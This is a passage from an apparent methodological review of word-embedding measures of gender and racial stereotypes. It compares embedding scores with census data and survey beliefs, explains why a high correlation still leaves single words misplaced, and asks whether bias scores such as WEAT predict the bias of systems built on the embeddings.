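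To separate stereotypes from actual employment, Garg and colleagues predicted both the embedding scores and the crowd workers' ratings from women's share of each occupation in the census, then compared the residuals, which had a correlation of 0.81. Occupations that people rated as more female than the census share predicted also tended to have higher embedding scores than it predicted. This is the paper's best evidence that the scores reflect stereotypes as well as employment.

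The historical results are weaker. Garg and colleagues conclude that a given score corresponds to about the same share of women in any decade, but a single line fitted to all the decades had an r² of only 0.236, so this is true on average and not for each occupation. In every decade, occupations with equal numbers of men and women scored closer to men. Garg and colleagues call this an additional bias against women, but some of it could come from the constant in the formula or from the effect of word frequency.

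"Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes" warns against interpreting the ranks of single words. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 and had dropped out of the top hundred by 1990, which fits its history as a medical term. Yet in the Google News vectors it is still more strongly associated with women than "emotional", which had moved toward women over the century.

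### Seventeen kinds of belief

Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?*, compared embedding scores with beliefs about 57 kinds of people, such as "judge", "thug" and "toddler". They asked 247 online respondents to rate these kinds of people on seventeen scales, with 15 respondents rating each kind. The scales covered gender, age, five racial and ethnic categories, seven institutions such as politics and medicine, and whether such people are good, powerful and active. Joseph and Morgan then scored the same words in twelve published embeddings, using several anchor sets and formulas, and repeated the analysis on three older surveys.

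The correlation between scores and survey answers averaged 0.32 over all these combinations. It depended most on the belief being measured. On average, scores matched the survey best for associations with institutions, well for gender, and poorly for race and age. The choice of embedding could lower the correlation by up to 0.35, while the choice of formula made little difference. In one case, replacing the usual gender anchor words with words from the survey's own gender scale lowered the correlation by about 0.5.

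Most of the contrast between gender and race has a statistical explanation. Respondents' average ratings varied widely on gender and much less on race, and the same amount of noise obscures small differences more than large ones. Across the seventeen scales, the variance of the ratings correlated at 0.91 with how well the embeddings matched them.

The choice of words also favored gender. Twelve of the 57 words were gendered by definition, including "mother", "brother" and "lady". An embedding can place these correctly without containing any stereotype, so part of the good match for gender reflects only what the words mean. Joseph and Morgan acknowledge that a list of racialized words with no gendered ones might have reversed the result.

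For single beliefs, they checked whether the embedding ranked each kind of person correctly against others whom respondents had clearly rated higher or lower. It did so 74.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. That figure is favorable because they used whichever embedding, anchors and formula had worked best for each scale. Accuracy was almost perfect for the most extreme beliefs and much more variable near the middle. On the scale for Black people, the best method ranked "thug" and "criminal" correctly against all the others but misplaced "liberal".

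*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) similarly compares projections with human ratings, but for the token vectors inside language models. It uses 301 words, each rated on each scale by an average of 24 Americans. The relationship between projections and ratings was moderately weaker in Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 than in Gemma-3.

### Traits and animals

Zhang and colleagues used two word lists to test whether scores have the right sign. The first came from the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 questionnaire of traits that Americans considered desirable in men, such as "assertive", or in women, such as "compassionate". That list had 58 words, including related forms such as "assertiveness". The second had 13 pairs of animal names, such as "hen" and "rooster".

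The table gives the agreement between the signs and the expected genders, measured by kappa and averaged over the ten usual anchor pairs.

| | Difference of cosines | RIPA | Neighbour-based measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bem traits | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Animal names | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Because half the animals are female, the share of correct signs is (1 + kappa)/2. A kappa of 0.42 means 71% correct, and 0.15 means about 58%. On the traits, the three measures gave the correct sign about 59% of the time. Results varied widely between word pairs. With the difference of cosines, "mother" and "father" reached a kappa of 0.45 on the traits, but "woman" and "man" reached only 0.07. The neighbour-based measure with "woman" and "man" put "compassionate" on the men's side and "compassionately" on the women's.

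The animal test is more convincing than the trait test because a rooster, for example, is male by definition. But "lion" often means either sex, and news articles may use "bull" mainly for rising share prices. The trait test's standard is less certain because modern news writers may not share the ideals of 1974.

Both tests also use zero as the boundary between male and female, but the true boundary may lie elsewhere. If every animal's score shifted toward men, many signs would be wrong even if "lioness" still scored above "lion". Checking which word in each pair scores higher would avoid this problem. Testing the average of the ten anchor pairs would also help.

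### Why a high correlation leaves single words misplaced

A correlation describes a tendency across a whole list. If scores and beliefs both follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of r, the chance that the scores put two random words in the right order is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The same formula gives the chance that a word is on the correct side of the average.

| Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
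|---|---|
| 0.32 | 60% |
| 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.71 | 75% |
| 0.81 | 80% |
| 0.90 | 86% |

At 0.71, the figure for occupations in 2015, one word in four would score on the wrong side of the average. Most would be words that people have no strong belief about. A word whose true position is 0.25 standard deviations above the average would score below it 40% of the time, compared with 2% for a word 2 standard deviations above. This matches the pattern Joseph and Morgan found.

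With a correlation of 0.71, a researcher can say that occupations with more women tend to have higher scores. The researcher can also compare the average scores of long word lists, as long as no error, such as one caused by word frequency, affects a whole list.

Claims about one word need more evidence. If "librarian" scores 1 standard deviation above the average and the correlation is 0.71, its true position could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 standard deviations below the average to 2.1 above it. A researcher who wants to say how a newspaper wrote about librarians should read a sample of the sentences that mention them.

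### Do scores predict what systems do?

An auditor wants to know whether a system built on the vectors will treat people unfairly. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT can predict this. They made many versions of word2vec and FastText vectors with more or less bias, either by removing stereotypical or counter-stereotypical sentences before training or by moving the trained vectors closer together or farther apart.

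They then built a system on each version for one of two tasks. For coreference, or deciding which noun a pronoun refers to, they trained the vectors on Wikipedia and measured how much better the system did on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes than on sentences that didn't. For detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, they trained the vectors on tweets in the same language and compared accuracy for tweets aimed at different groups.

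No relationship held across all the conditions. WEAT correlated moderately and positively with bias in coreference for word2vec, but not significantly for FastText. For English hate speech, there was no overall relationship because two opposite trends cancelled out. WEAT rose with one measure of system bias when the researchers had altered the vectors, and fell with it when they had altered the text. In Spanish, WEAT had no overall positive correlation with bias concerning women or migrants.

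Even the direction of a system's bias could depend on the training method. Before any alteration, the English detector built on FastText had precision 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women. The detector built on word2vec had precision 4 points lower for hate speech aimed at men.

One objection is that the scores and the tests of the systems measured different biases. For example, WEAT compared words for mathematics and the arts, while the coreference test used occupations. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, therefore took the words for WEAT from each task's own data. They made 45 embeddings with different amounts of bias. WEAT's correlations with coreference bias were 0.83 to 0.91 with the matched words, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 with the standard WEAT words.

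Matching did not help with hate speech, where the correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.33 for gender and from −0.23 to 0.24 for race. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a hateful word alone doesn't make a tweet hate speech, so the detector relies on more than single-word associations. Coreference depends more directly on whether the vector for "nurse" is near the vector for "she".

The high correlations for coreference come from embeddings that the researchers had altered using expanded versions of the same lists of occupations and gendered words. They show that moving "nurse" toward "she" changes the program's behavior, but they are weaker evidence that WEAT could rank unaltered embeddings by how biased a system built on them would be. A zero score did not guarantee fairness either, since the coreference program still did about 10 points better on stereotypical sentences when WEAT was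 zero.

Studies of language models have had similar problems. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a score that had correlated strongly with system bias when researchers calculated both from the same dataset. The correlation fell to r² = 0.025 when the paper calculated the score from a different dataset. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) also notes that different scores can disagree and that changing a score can leave a system's behavior unchanged. An auditor should therefore test the system itself.

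People who study texts can reply that this objection doesn't apply to their work. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* defines gender stereotypes as patterns of word association in language, which can exist whether or not a hate-speech detector reproduces them. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues agree that WEAT remains a good descriptive measure for studying human texts.

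The reply is sound, but these studies still have to show that the score reflects the text. Training can exaggerate an association, and word frequency can create a false one. A researcher who wants to say what Japanese people thought in 1930 must also show that the score matches their beliefs, and there may be no surveys to check it against. Defining a stereotype as the score itself would avoid both requirements, but the findings would then only describe cosines between vectors.

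### The Proxy Presumption

In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often take a convenient geometric quantity, such as cosine similarity, and call it "bias" or "creativity" without showing that it measures that concept. They object that embeddings mix the concept with other properties of a text, such as topic and style.

Their main argument is mathematical. Suppose a text depends on several independent, normally distributed factors, one of which is the concept. Rotating these factors gives new factors that are mixtures of the old ones but generate texts with exactly the same distribution. A program that learns only from the texts therefore can't distinguish the concept from a mixture of the concept and another factor, such as the topic.

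This proof doesn't directly apply to projection scores, because the anchor words help determine which direction to use, and rotating the whole space leaves the scores unchanged. But anchor words rarely differ in only one respect, so the concept direction can still mix gender with formality or age. Li and colleagues also point out that even if the direction isolated the concept perfectly, researchers would still have to choose a formula, and different formulas can rank words differently.

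Li and colleagues reviewed 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that measure social concepts in text. Eleven fully reported reliability, but only one fully showed agreement with an independent measure. None fully showed that its score was distinct from topic, style and similar influences, though eleven had partial evidence. The review covers many kinds of computational measures and could count only the checks that the papers reported. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the review would have been stronger if independent raters had assessed each paper.

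They ask researchers to define the concept first, list what might be confused with it, and have experts examine the highest and lowest scores. Researchers should then report five kinds of evidence. The last three go beyond simple agreement. The right-hand column shows how each kind applies to gender scores for occupations.

| Evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Reliability | The scores barely change under reasonable changes of method. |
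| Convergent validity | They agree with people's ratings of the same occupations. |
| Discriminant and incremental validity | Frequency and topic don't explain the scores, which help predict the ratings even after allowing for both. |
| Known groups | Occupations that experts consider stereotypically female score above those they consider stereotypically male. |
| Prediction | The scores predict an outcome that stereotypes should affect, and fail to predict one that they should not. |

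Li and colleagues consider reliability and the third kind of evidence the minimum. They don't think an ordinary correlation with human ratings is enough, because the measure and the raters may make the same error. For example, a toxicity detector may agree with human raters partly because both wrongly rate African American English as toxic.

They tried these two checks on a measure of gratitude in online comments. Eight versions of the method agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.85. But topic alone explained 78% of the variation in the scores, which is a warning sign by their standards. When added to length, style and topic as predictors, the score still slightly raised the chance of ranking a grateful comment above another comment, from 96.6% to 98.3%.

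However, the warning may be mistaken. Li and colleagues measured topic from the words in each comment, and those words include "thanks", so their control for topic probably contained much of the gratitude they wanted to detect. Similarly, a researcher who controls for topic using words such as "ward", "patient" and "midwife" may remove part of the gender stereotype about nurses along with the subject of medicine.
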